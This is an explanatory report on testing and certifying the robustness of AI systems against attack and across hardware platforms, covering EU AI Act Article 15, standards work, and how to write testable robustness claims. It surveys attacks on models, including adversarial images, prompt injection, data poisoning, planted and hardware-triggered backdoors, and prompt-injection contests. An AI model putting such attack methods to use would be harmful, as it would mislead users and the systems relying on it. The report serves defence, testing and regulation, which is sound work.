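# Technical robustness of AI systems: testing and certifying resistance to attack and consistent behaviour across platforms

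## What robustness against attackers and across platforms means

Technical robustness is an AI system's ability to keep to behaviour specified as acceptable when inputs, attackers or operating conditions change. Specialists in adversarial machine learning study how people can deliberately make a learning system fail, and which defences help. Deployment engineers study what happens when a model runs on other chips, under other software or in a cloud service, rather than on the computer where its developers tested it. Showing that a system is fit for use requires both kinds of research, because a system that scores well in the laboratory can still fail in either way.

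An attacker can make an image classifier, a program that assigns each picture one label from a fixed set, mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign by making a small, carefully chosen change to the image. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists this as a well-known case. Much more capable models share the weakness. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) altered pictures so slightly that they still looked ordinary to a person, yet the changes led commercial models of spring 2026 that answer questions about images to respond confidently as if the pictures showed something else. In hundreds of attempts to make the models misidentify people or accept explicit images, success rates ranged from 22% to 100% across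 six models.

The other kind of failure, inconsistent behaviour across platforms, can occur without an attacker. In *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment*, Michelson, Muric and colleagues (2026) gave a small language model, LFM2 2.6B, multiple-choice questions about what a drone should do next. They ran the same model file on a Mac and on a Qualcomm robotics board. Accuracy was similar, at 69.3% on the Mac and 68.3% on the board, but the answers differed on 224 of 1,999 questions, about one in nine. Only the Mac was right on 79 of these, only the board was right on 59, and the two gave different wrong answers on the other 86. When the researchers reran 20 of the 224 questions three times on each machine, all 20 disagreements recurred. The software running the model also differed between the machines, so the experiment does not establish that the chip caused the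 disagreements.

### Robustness and its neighbours

Accuracy measures how often, or how closely, a system's outputs match the correct ones. It is a poor guide to robustness, as the drone experiment shows. The reverse is also true, since a model that answered C to every drone question would give the same answers on any machine and under any attack, but would score 25.3%. A robustness requirement therefore has to include some minimum standard of correct behaviour, or a useless system will meet it.

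Reliability is closely related to robustness. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its voluntary risk-management framework, takes its definitions from international standards. A reliable item performs as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions, whereas robustness is about what happens when the conditions change. Safety concerns harm to people, property or the environment. A film recommender can be fragile without being dangerous, while a drone controller can behave exactly as specified and still hit someone if the specification doesn't account for people.

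Ordinary cybersecurity protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of computers, networks and data, but an attacker of an AI system may not need to breach any of these. Zhang and colleagues submitted pictures, as any customer might, without breaking into a server. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning from attacks on the underlying computers. They add that the first kind is hard to prevent because the widely used learning algorithms have no security proofs comparable to those that cryptographers can often give for their algorithms under stated conditions. Most defences are therefore trusted because they have worked so far.

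"Robustness" means different things in different documents. The OECD's *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)* uses it for withstanding adverse conditions, including digital security risks. Article 15 of the EU AI Act uses it more narrowly. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) interprets "robustness" in the article as covering unintentional errors and faults, and "cybersecurity" as covering resistance to deliberate manipulation. An EU lawyer would therefore treat what machine-learning researchers call adversarial robustness (robustness against deliberate attempts to make the system fail) as mostly a cybersecurity matter. A contract that requires only "robustness" doesn't specify which of these the buyer wanted.

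### From trained model to deployed system

A trained model consists of many numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. A classifier computes a score fₖ(x; θ) for each possible label k, given input x and parameters θ, and outputs the label with the highest score. During training, software runs through many examples and adjusts θ until the scores fit the known answers. People don't write down the resulting rules, and they can't tell from the model file how the model will treat an input unlike those in training.

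Three more steps usually lie between this file and a working product. Conversion rewrites the model in a format that the target's software can load. It often includes quantization, which stores and computes the model's numbers with fewer bits, for example as 8-bit integers (INT8) instead of 32-bit floating point (FP32). Compilation translates the model's operations into instructions for a particular chip. During serving, software receives requests, prepares the inputs, groups requests into batches, runs the model and turns its scores into answers. Some of these steps merge on small devices, and their names vary between authors.

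An attacker who can reach the training data can change what a model learns, but a model can also break without an attacker when it is converted to another numerical format. When Michelson and colleagues first reduced Google's Gemma 3n model from one 16-bit format to 4 bits, they got "not a number" instead of scores on all six requests they sampled. Starting from a different 16-bit format, they got a working model that scored 70.2%, the best of the text-generating models they tried. They warn that a model broken by conversion can still produce output that looks like an answer, so it can be mistaken for one that works but performs poorly.

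Compilers can also introduce errors. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults that degraded its Claude models in August and September 2025. In one, new code for choosing the next word exposed a hidden bug in the compiler for Google's TPU chips. A routine for quickly finding the most probable words then sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and configurations. Whether the bug appeared also depended on which operations ran before it and whether engineers had turned on their debugging tools.

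### Kinds of attack

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the stage at which they happen, by the attacker's goal, and by what the attacker knows and controls. For practical purposes five kinds matter most:

- Altered inputs (evasion): the attacker changes what the finished model receives, such as the pixels of an image, so that its output is wrong while a person often sees nothing amiss.
- Hostile instructions (prompt injection): the attacker writes commands into text that a language model processes, either directly in the conversation or hidden in a web page or document that the model will read later.
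- Poisoned data: the attacker adds or changes training examples so that the model learns something false.
- Planted backdoors: the attacker gives the model a hidden behaviour that stays dormant until a chosen trigger appears.
- Theft of models or data: the attacker questions the model until its answers give away its inner workings or its training data, for instance whether a certain patient's record was among them.

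Other attacks only slow a service down or make it unavailable. The list of attacks is still growing, mainly because language models now act as agents, browsing the web or running programs on a user's behalf. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) is a draft successor to the 2025 catalogue and concentrates on agents. It uses "SI", for Super Intelligence, where the 2025 edition uses "AI", which affects searches for it. NIST (2026) is taking comments on the draft until 18 December.

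Any claim about resisting these attacks depends on a threat model, which is a set of assumptions about what an attacker knows, what they can change and what resources they have. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its weights. In a black-box attack, they can only send inputs and see outputs. Keeping a system's details secret protects it less than one might hope. Zhang and colleagues had black-box access to the commercial models, so they prepared their pictures on publicly available ones and found that the effect carried over.

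### Layers of a platform

A platform is everything on which a model runs. Each layer can alter the output while the model and the input stay the same.

| Layer | What it does | How a change can reach the output |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | Carries out the arithmetic | Different chips add numbers in a different order and round differently |
| Number format | Fixes how many bits hold each number | Fewer bits mean coarser rounding |
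| Compiler | Turns the model's operations into chip instructions | It may reorder steps, switch precision or contain bugs |
| Runtime | Loads the model file and executes it | It may lack an operation or carry it out differently |
| Hosting service | Receives, batches and routes requests | Batch size, padding or a wrong server can change the result |

The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the result, because it rounds after each step. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, 1000 + 4 gives 1004, which rounds to 1000, and adding the other 4 again leaves 1000. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 1000 + 8 = 1008, which rounds to 1010. Real chips keep far more digits, but a model performs an enormous number of additions, and the differences can accumulate.

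Differences in arithmetic are usually too small to change a classifier's label. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, trained 180 text classifiers and found that these differences alone changed a label only where the two leading labels were almost tied. Padding, the filler that makes all texts in a batch equally long, had a larger effect in some models. It shifted the recorded position of every real word, so the model in effect received a different input, and labels changed even where the classifier had been confident. They also warn that scores can move a long way while the label stays the same, which matters to anyone who acts on the scores themselves, for example by blocking every message above 0.9.

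A camera or microphone adds variation before the input reaches any of these layers. In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020) traced much of the difference in outputs between phones to image compression and processing, which happen before the model runs.

Attackers can also exploit differences between platforms. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) writes the classifier's scores as fₖ(x; θ, h), where h is the chip, and describes cases in which the same model gives the same input one label on chip h₁ and another on h₂. If an attacker can arrange such a case, the chip becomes the trigger, and someone who tests only on h₁ will never see the hidden behaviour.

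### Who does what

Suppose a company sells a drone decision system to a mountain-rescue service. The company is the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market under its own name. If the system counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act, the provider is responsible for its compliance. The rescue service is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its work. A tester, who may work for the provider or an outside laboratory, attacks the system and compares its behaviour across platforms. An auditor examines whether the evidence supports the provider's claims. A certifier issues a formal statement that the system meets a standard or a law. Where EU law requires an outside certifier, this is a notified body, which a member state designates. The regulator enforces the rules and can demand the evidence. One organisation may hold several of these roles, and providers often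 test their own products.

Cloud hosts fit this scheme badly, although they control much of the platform. Anthropic offered the same Claude models through its own service, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI. In another of its 2025 faults, a routing error sent some requests to servers set up for an upcoming version that would accept much longer inputs. The fault affected 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model in the worst hour, while on Bedrock it peaked at 0.18% and on Vertex AI it affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests. For some weeks, deployers got a slightly different product depending on the channel through which they had bought the model.

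### Test results and assurance

A test result records what one version of a system did under certain conditions. Assurance is a justified judgement that the evidence is enough for a stated purpose. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes auditing from testing on this basis. It has the auditor start from an explicit robustness claim, decide whether the collected evidence is adequate to support it, and state the limits of that decision. For example, a classifier that keeps its accuracy on noisy images has passed a test for noise, but this doesn't show that it can handle fog, let alone a deliberate attempt to fool it.

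The drone experiment shows that whether a test on one machine is enough depends on its purpose. LFM2 beat a smaller rival, Qwen2.5 1.5B, by more than 27 percentage points on both machines, so the Mac run was enough to decide which model to try on the board. It was not enough to tell the rescue service that the drone will make the same decisions in the air as the model made on the Mac. Michelson and colleagues found that LFM2's one-point loss of accuracy could easily be chance (p = 0.11), but their significance test only compares how often each machine was right and does not measure how many individual decisions changed.

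An attack test can prove that a system has a weakness but not that it has none, because a failed attack shows only that this attack, with this much effort, did not work. Zhang and colleagues treat their success rates as lower bounds, since a real attacker could try many variants in private and use the one that worked. The lowest rate in their range, 22%, therefore does not imply 78% protection.

A passed test is also weak evidence if a broken system would have passed it too. Anthropic had strict standards for equivalent behaviour across its chips and ran regular evaluations, but these checks missed the degradation users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. An auditor would want to know whether the tester had ever run the evaluation on a version of the system with a known fault.

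What an auditor can test depends on their access to the system. Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish black-box access, which allows only queries, from white-box access to weights and internal computations, and from access "outside the box" to code, documentation and the provider's own test results. Without "outside the box" access, an auditor of a cloud service may be unable to tell which chip or number format produced the answers.

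Evidence of robustness also becomes outdated, because the data, the model and the platform all change after approval. In June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof, modelled on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that supports continuous monitoring and updating as the way to secure AI systems.

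## Finding the general rules that apply

In Europe the first law to check is the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, because the robustness rules in its Article 15 apply across sectors. Those rules cover only systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, so a provider has to classify its system first.

### Is the system high-risk?

A system can qualify as high-risk under either of two annexes. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as education, employment and law enforcement, and a system built for one of these is high-risk unless it poses no significant risk of harm. Annex I lists EU product laws, and a system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, for which one of these laws requires a third-party conformity assessment (a check by an outside body).

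In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act and narrowed the meaning of "safety component". Software that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. For example, a camera system that stops a saw when a hand comes near is a safety component, but software that schedules the saw's jobs normally isn't.

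Article 15 applies directly to products under the laws in Section A of Annex I, such as those on medical devices, but not to products under the laws in Section B, such as those on civil aviation. For Section B products, the sector's own rules are to include corresponding requirements.

| Example | Where it falls | Does Article 15 apply? | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that decides on university applications | Annex III | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
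| Diagnostic software that needs outside assessment as a medical device | Annex I, Section A | Yes, within the medical-device assessment | 2 August 2028 |
| AI safety component of a factory robot | Annex I, Section B | No, but machinery law will carry matching requirements | By 2 August 2028 |
| General-purpose model with "systemic risk" | Article 55 | No, but the provider owes "adequate" cybersecurity | Already applies |
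| Film recommender | Neither annex | No | – |

Machinery, including factory robots, is the latest addition to Section B. The European Parliament and Council moved it from Section A to avoid overlapping rules. The Commission must now add health and safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect those in the AI Act, including Article 15. Robot makers will therefore still have robustness duties, but under the Machinery Regulation. Fewer AI Act requirements may also apply to products still in Section A. By 2 August 2027, the Commission has to specify where Section A laws already protect people at least as well as Articles 9 to 15, so that providers need not meet the same requirement twice.

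The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk when its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Nolte and colleagues found that even the providers of these models have a cybersecurity duty but no explicit robustness duty. Article 55 does not require them to show that the model copes with noisy or unfamiliar data, but a company that builds such a model into a high-risk system has to show this for the system.

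Both dates in the table were postponed, from August 2026 for Annex III and from August 2027 for Annex I. The legislators said this was because standards and national authorities were not ready on time. Systems on the market before the relevant date, and later units of the same type and model, are exempt from the requirements until their design changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

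### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in all three throughout the system's life cycle. The Act gives no number for "appropriate", but other articles narrow it somewhat. The provider must take account of the system's purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, and may leave some risk if what remains is acceptable. The provider must also revisit this judgement, because the Act treats risk management as a continuous process.

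"Consistent" has no definition either. Nolte and colleagues suggest reading it as low variance over time. Suppose one model scores 91%, 90% and 91% in three successive months, and another scores 97%, 85% and 90%. Their averages are identical, but only the first is consistent in this sense. Some variation is unavoidable, and it is unclear how much the law allows.

Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Paragraph 3 requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. The choice of metric also affects how robust a system appears, because testers often measure robustness as a loss of accuracy under changed conditions. For example, a model examines 1,000 scans, of which 50 show a disease. It finds 45 of the 50 when the scans are clean but only 25 when they are noisy,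 and it never raises a false alarm. Its overall accuracy drops only from 99.5% to 97.5%, which looks harmless, but the share of sick patients it finds drops from 90% to 50%. A provider who reports only overall accuracy follows the wording of a vague rule but hides this failure.

Under paragraph 4, systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies arising inside the system or in its surroundings, such as when a new X-ray machine formats its images differently. The provider must take both technical and organisational measures, and may use redundancy, such as a backup system. The paragraph also covers feedback loops in systems that continue learning after release, where outputs influence later training data. For instance, a lender gets repayment data only from the applicants its model accepted, so the data may never show which rejections were wrong. Models that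 don't learn after release can also be affected when their decisions change the world around them. Nolte and colleagues argue that a provider may still have to deal with this under paragraph 1, because it reduces accuracy.

Paragraph 5 deals with unauthorised people who try to change a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its weaknesses. Where appropriate, the provider needs measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning, model poisoning (corrupting ready-made components used in training), adversarial examples (altered inputs, also called evasion), confidentiality attacks (theft of models or data) and model flaws.

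Prompt injection belongs in a test plan even though it is not on the list, because the list is not exhaustive and a hostile instruction is plainly an attempt to alter a system's outputs. "Model flaws" is the least clear item, because it has no established counterpart in machine-learning research. Nolte and colleagues take it to mean flaws that let someone exploit a weakness specific to AI. They propose identifying such weaknesses by imagining the model replaced with hand-written rules and asking whether the weakness would disappear. For example, a stop-sign classifier's sensitivity to small stickers would disappear, but a stolen administrator password would still work.

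The second-to-last paragraph requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to accidents, while the last requires only that they be "resilient" to attacks. Nolte and colleagues infer that the second standard is slightly lower because providers have less control over attackers than over their own faults. This is an interpretation, and no court has been shown to share it. Their other main point, which affects testers more immediately, is that the Act regulates whole systems, while most robustness research tests only models. A provider therefore also has to assess the sensors, databases, filters and other components, and then work out what the results mean for the whole system.

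### Where platforms come in

The Act sets no general duty to make AI systems portable. A provider may support only one chip and one operating system. Article 15 does not mention chips, compilers or cloud services.

The rules address platforms mainly through the technical documentation, whose contents Annex IV lists. The provider must describe the hardware on which the system is meant to run, the relevant software and firmware versions, and the forms in which it sells the system, such as a download or an online interface. The documentation must also contain the test reports and the metrics used for accuracy and robustness. An authority can therefore compare the tests with the intended hardware and ask, for example, why every test ran on a data-centre processor when customers use a small board in a vehicle. If the documentation names two chips and the tests cover only one, the provider has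 no direct evidence that the system performs as required on the other.

It is less clear whether different answers on different platforms would breach Article 15. Michelson and colleagues' drone model gave different answers to about one question in nine on two machines, but its accuracy was almost the same on both. Paragraph 1 requires consistent levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and a provider could argue that the model met that requirement. A regulator could answer that paragraph 4 covers "inconsistencies" within the system. A buyer who needs the same decision on every platform should put that requirement in the contract rather than rely on either argument.

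Contracts matter for cloud services too, since the provider may not know what runs behind the interface. Article 25 requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of the models, tools, services and components that go into it. The agreement must specify the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The European Parliament and Council made breaches of this duty punishable by a fine. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not. For a hosted model, the agreement is the natural place to require notice when the chip or number format changes.

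Smaller companies may give the Annex IV information on a simplified form, which the Commission must draw up and assessors must accept. A buyer who depends on platform details may need to ask for them separately.

### Meeting the cybersecurity part through another law

Many AI systems are also "products with digital elements" under the Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, which sets security requirements for hardware and software. If a high-risk system and its manufacturer's processes meet that act's essential requirements, the law can treat the system as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. This rule was already in the Cyber Resilience Act, but legislators copied it into Article 42 of the AI Act in 2026 so that providers would notice it.

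The shortcut applies only to the Article 15 requirements that the manufacturer covers in its EU declaration of conformity, the formal statement that the product meets the law. If the evidence behind the declaration dealt with passwords, encryption and updates but not poisoned data or manipulated inputs, the declaration would not cover all of those requirements. The shortcut also doesn't cover accuracy or robustness, so a provider whose university admissions software qualified would still have to show that the software copes with faults and unfamiliar applications. The shortcut isn't available for medical devices or motor vehicles, because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes them.

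Standards for this route have only begun to appear. The first came out on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

A certificate under the EU Cybersecurity Act can also count towards Article 15 of the AI Act. According to Nolte and colleagues, the Cybersecurity Act treats accidental threats as part of cybersecurity, whereas the AI Act places them under robustness, so it is uncertain how much of Article 15 such a certificate would cover.

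### The state of the standards

The Act leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards, which are voluntary. Once the European Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a provider who follows it meets the requirements it covers. The Commission explains that this shifts the burden of proof to the authorities. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, with separate items for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

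The original deadline was 30 April 2025. When the work fell behind, CEN and CENELEC decided to have a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming for the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls the decision exceptional. The faster process has raised concerns about openness. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on 27 November 2026 the ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked for more transparency in how the standards are made.

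One standard, EN 18286, has completed the process. It covers quality management, meaning the procedures by which a provider runs its development, checks and corrections. It was the first standard that CEN and CENELEC approved for the Act, in June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). The Commission announced its citation in the Official Journal on 19 October, as Ingenieros.es reported in *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). A provider who follows the standard gains a presumption of conformity for its procedures, but not for its classifier's resistance to attack.

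The robustness standard is harder to find because its number has changed. It was long prEN 18229-2, "Accuracy and robustness" ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). By July 2026, *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, listed that number as "Transparency". Robustness now has its own part, Part 5. The German standards institute, DIN, began a project on it on 4 August 2026, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* entry, and opened one for accuracy, Part 4, the same day. DIN still shows the old title above a summary about transparency. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, also refers to the old title in its robustness guide, a non-binding document meant to help providers until the standards arrive. Anyone who buys prEN 18229-2 today to learn about robustness may get the wrong document.

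Work on cybersecurity is further along. CEN-CENELEC's draft *Artificial intelligence* (prEN 18282) went out to national standards bodies for comment in May 2026, and one catalogue lists its publication date as January 2027. It sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each of the five items in Article 15(5). It also fills some of the gaps in the Act by defining direct and indirect prompt injection and describing a model flaw as a weakness in a model's design, architecture, configuration or implementation that someone exploits. Its testing chapter covers assumptions about what the attacker knows, events in the life cycle that trigger new tests, red-team exercises (in which testers play the attacker) and acceptance criteria. The draft does not cover ordinary server and network security.

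Without a full set of standards, manufacturers may be unable to avoid an outside assessment. Some product laws let them skip it if they have applied harmonised standards. For products containing high-risk AI, the amended Act allows this only if the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, covering all the system requirements in Articles 8 to 15. EN 18286 doesn't cover those requirements, so applying it alone doesn't meet this condition.

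Standards written for other purposes can help a tester. ETSI EN 304 223, from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems from design to retirement. ETSI wrote it outside the Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC, and following it doesn't create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

The international ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks, the layered models behind most current AI. Part 1 surveys three families of methods. Statistical methods measure how far performance drops on altered data, formal methods give mathematical proofs under restrictive assumptions, and empirical methods rely on experiments and expert judgement. Part 2 covers formal methods in more depth. Part 3, still a draft, gives a methodology for statistical methods, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI)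 — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*. The series offers little to a provider whose system uses another kind of model.

For portability, the most useful documents are two "quality models", which are structured vocabularies for describing software. ISO/IEC 25010 long listed portability as a main characteristic, divided into how easily people can adapt, install and replace a product. Its 2023 edition renames the characteristic "flexibility" and broadens it to include scalability. ISO/IEC 25059, which is being revised, extends the vocabulary to AI and places robustness under reliability. Neither document sets a pass mark, but a buyer can use their terms to write the portability requirement that the AI Act lacks.

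### The voluntary American framework

The AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in 2023, addresses many of the same topics but has no legal force. It has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under "measure", an organisation evaluates and documents the system's security and resilience, shows that the system is valid and reliable, and records how far its results hold beyond the conditions in which it was developed. If the organisation has tested the system on only one platform, it can record that limit as part of that last item.

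NIST's framework lets each organisation decide how much risk it will tolerate. The AI Act sets no numerical limit either, but a European regulator can reject the provider's choice and impose a penalty. An organisation can use the framework to arrange its evidence for both its own risk decisions and compliance with the Act, though following it creates no presumption of conformity under European law.

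### Are the rules too vague to test?

Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lost in Vagueness* that Article 15 gives providers general objectives but no parameters, metrics or thresholds. They also think no single definition of robustness could fill the gap. A tester has to know which aspect of performance should stay stable and which changes it should withstand, and both depend on the use, the data and the type of model.

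Two studies of medical image classifiers tested different kinds of robustness. One tested a model that detects kidney cancer in tissue slides against six attack methods, each at three strengths. The other trained a tuberculosis model on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on X-rays from the United States. Both measured how well the model separated sick patients from healthy ones before and after the attacks or the switch to American X-rays. But success in the first test would not show how the kidney model handles patients from another country, nor would success in the second show how the tuberculosis model handles deliberate manipulation.

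Tamponi and colleagues therefore propose layered standards. General standards would set the shared principles and terms, and domain standards would list the changes that matter in each domain and suitable ways to test for them. A public repository would collect current methods and benchmarks, and providers could propose new ones between official revisions. They point out that the Commission's own request allows for specifications by sector, and that the Commission expects at least a range of technical options. So far, the drafts are moving away from sector-specific standards. The new accuracy part is "not specific to any particular sector", according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a summary on an EU-funded standards site.

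There are good reasons not to write thresholds into the law itself. Attackers change their methods, so a fixed threshold based on today's attacks could soon let weak systems pass. A failure rate that is tolerable for sorting job applications may be too high for diagnosing cancer. prEN 18282 adds that defensive techniques are not equally mature for every kind of system. It allows a provider to use alternative measures if it justifies them in the documentation, and states that the standard does not guarantee protection against all possible attacks. General rules are also easier to maintain than dozens of sector documents, and the standards bodies are already late with the general ones.

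These reasons support leaving the number out of Article 15 but not out of the provider's file. If nobody fixes a threshold before testing, a provider can pick the metric, the attack and the pass mark after seeing the results, as the noisy scans example shows. Nolte and colleagues call this danger "robustness hacking" and call for research into it. Standards could reduce it by requiring each provider to state and justify its threshold in advance, without prescribing one score for everyone. Sector standards could then set minimum values where there is enough evidence to choose them.

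## Writing a robustness claim that can be tested

A provider can set a pass mark in advance only if the robustness claim is precise enough. Owotogbe and colleagues define a robustness claim as an assertion that an identified system will keep to stated acceptable behaviour, under specified conditions and by stated criteria. "The system shall be robust" specifies none of these, and neither do some checklists. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) turns the Act's requirements into a list of checks, but its check for attacks covers only whether someone has done adversarial testing. A provider could answer yes after trying one weak attack, or a strong one that succeeded every time.

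A testable claim has five parts: the system and its version, the platforms, the changes or attacks allowed, the behaviour required, and a threshold with its statistical confidence.

### A bad claim and a better one

The example from here on is invented, and so are its numbers unless a source is named. A company sells a classifier that checks chest X-rays for pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall that can make the lung collapse. It gives each X-ray a score from 0 to 100 and flags those that score above 50. Flagged X-rays go to the front of the radiologist's queue, and the radiologist reads the others later. The classifier runs in FP32 on a graphics processor in the hospital and in INT8 on the chip of a portable scanner.

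The company first drafts this claim: "The classifier is robust to adversarial attacks and performs consistently on all supported devices, with accuracy above 95%."

A program that never flags anything could meet the only number in this draft. In *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, 21 of 940 examinations showed a pneumothorax, so such a program would have been right 97.8% of the time. The draft also doesn't say which attacks or devices it covers, or what "consistently" means. The second draft fills in all five parts:

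| Part | Second draft |
|---|---|
| System and version | Version 2.3: the weights, the software that prepares the image, the 8-bit conversion and the cut-off score of 50 |
| Platforms | The hospital's graphics processor (FP32) and the scanner's chip (INT8), each with named compiler, runtime and driver versions |
| Changes and attacks | Platform change: the same unaltered X-ray runs on the scanner's chip instead of the graphics processor. Attack: someone with a copy of the model uses a fixed list of methods, with up to 1,000 search steps per X-ray, and may alter the X-ray in any way that leaves a radiologist's reading unchanged |
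| Required behaviour | If the graphics processor flags a pneumothorax in the unaltered X-ray, the flag survives the change or attack. On unaltered X-rays, each platform finds at least 90% of pneumothoraces and flags at most 15% of other X-rays |
| Threshold and confidence | With 95% confidence, the platform change removes fewer than 1% of these flags, and the attack removes fewer than 5%, counting a flag as lost if it disappears on either platform |

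The company names more than the weights because the claim, like the AI Act, covers a whole system. The cut-off score matters as much as the rest because lowering it makes the classifier flag more X-rays. In *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence*, a hospital evaluation of another chest X-ray product, the manufacturer had fixed the cut-off beforehand, and nobody tuned it on the study's patients.

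Counting lost flags separates robustness from ordinary inaccuracy, because even good products miss some pneumothoraces in unaltered X-rays. For example, RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI* lists a triage tool, cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration, that found 94.2% of pneumothoraces and correctly left 90.8% of other X-rays unflagged. Tamponi and colleagues likewise recommend measuring performance under standard conditions before deciding how far it may fall. The minimum standards for unaltered X-rays rule out a chip that never loses a flag only because it flags every X-ray.

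### Choosing the attacker

A threat model should start with someone who has a reason to attack. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) mentions insurance fraud and getting a scan past an automated screening flag. The attacker's goal determines which errors to count. A clinic that wants to bill for treating healthy people would try to cause false alarms, while an intruder who wants to harm patients would try to make the system miss disease. The second draft covers only missed disease under attack, so the company should state that it excludes false alarms and explain why.

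Next, the company decides what to assume the attacker knows. An attacker could buy a portable scanner second-hand and take it apart, so the company assumes that the attacker has the classifier's weights. It also assumes that the attacker can design an attack against version 2.3 and its defences after both are final, which is called an adaptive attack. If the classifier ran only as a cloud service, the company might reasonably assume that the attacker knew less and limit the number of queries.

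A robustness claim should also state the number of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. *Fair ASR* (2026), which tests ways to make language models break their rules, therefore reports attack success as a curve showing, for each budget B, the share of requests on which the attacker succeeds within B calls to the model. In the prompt-injection contest described in *LLMail-Inject* (2025), teams that eventually beat a text-classifier defence made 89 submissions on average before their first success, compared with 506 for a defence that used a language model as judge. The number of submissions varied enormously between teams, so neither average is a safe limit.

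The hardest part of writing a robustness claim is deciding what the attacker may change. Researchers who work on images often let the attacker add any change δ to an image x whose size ‖δ‖ is at most ε. In one common version, ‖δ‖ is the largest change to any single pixel. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, ε = 8 lets the attacker make every pixel up to 8 steps lighter or darker. Robust accuracy under this limit is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly for every permitted δ. The limit is easy to state and lets researchers compare models, but it may not match how anyone would attack a real product.

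Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real system whose attacker would need to make changes that nobody could notice, and found no compelling case. People who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing crop the picture or film a television screen, because their viewers don't mind. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. A limit on how much each pixel can change is also a poor measure of what people notice. A radiologist won't see the difference if an X-ray moves sideways by one pixel, but pixels along the edges of the ribs can change by far more than the limit permits.

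*Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (Pal, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a pixel-based test can miss. The researchers attacked chest X-ray classifiers with three standard pixel methods and with an image generator that redrew each X-ray so that it still looked real. They measured AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random diseased X-ray above a random healthy one (0.5 is no better than guessing). One classifier for atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) had an AUROC of 0.756 on unaltered X-rays and between 0.689 and 0.745 under the pixel attacks. The redrawn X-rays reduced it to 0.565.

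In the atelectasis task, a clinician's reading stayed the same for 95.9% of the redrawn X-rays, so the classifier had usually failed on an image that still showed the same thing. The evidence is weaker for the 15-disease task, where the reading stayed the same for only 73.8%, because some of the redrawn X-rays may have come to show something else. Pal and colleagues call for more than one radiologist in future tests.

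For this reason, the second draft uses the radiologist's reading as its limit. That makes the test more expensive, since radiologists have to check altered X-rays. The company must also decide in advance how many readers it needs and what happens when they disagree. Judging by Pal and colleagues' results, an ordinary classifier would fail the attack part of the claim.

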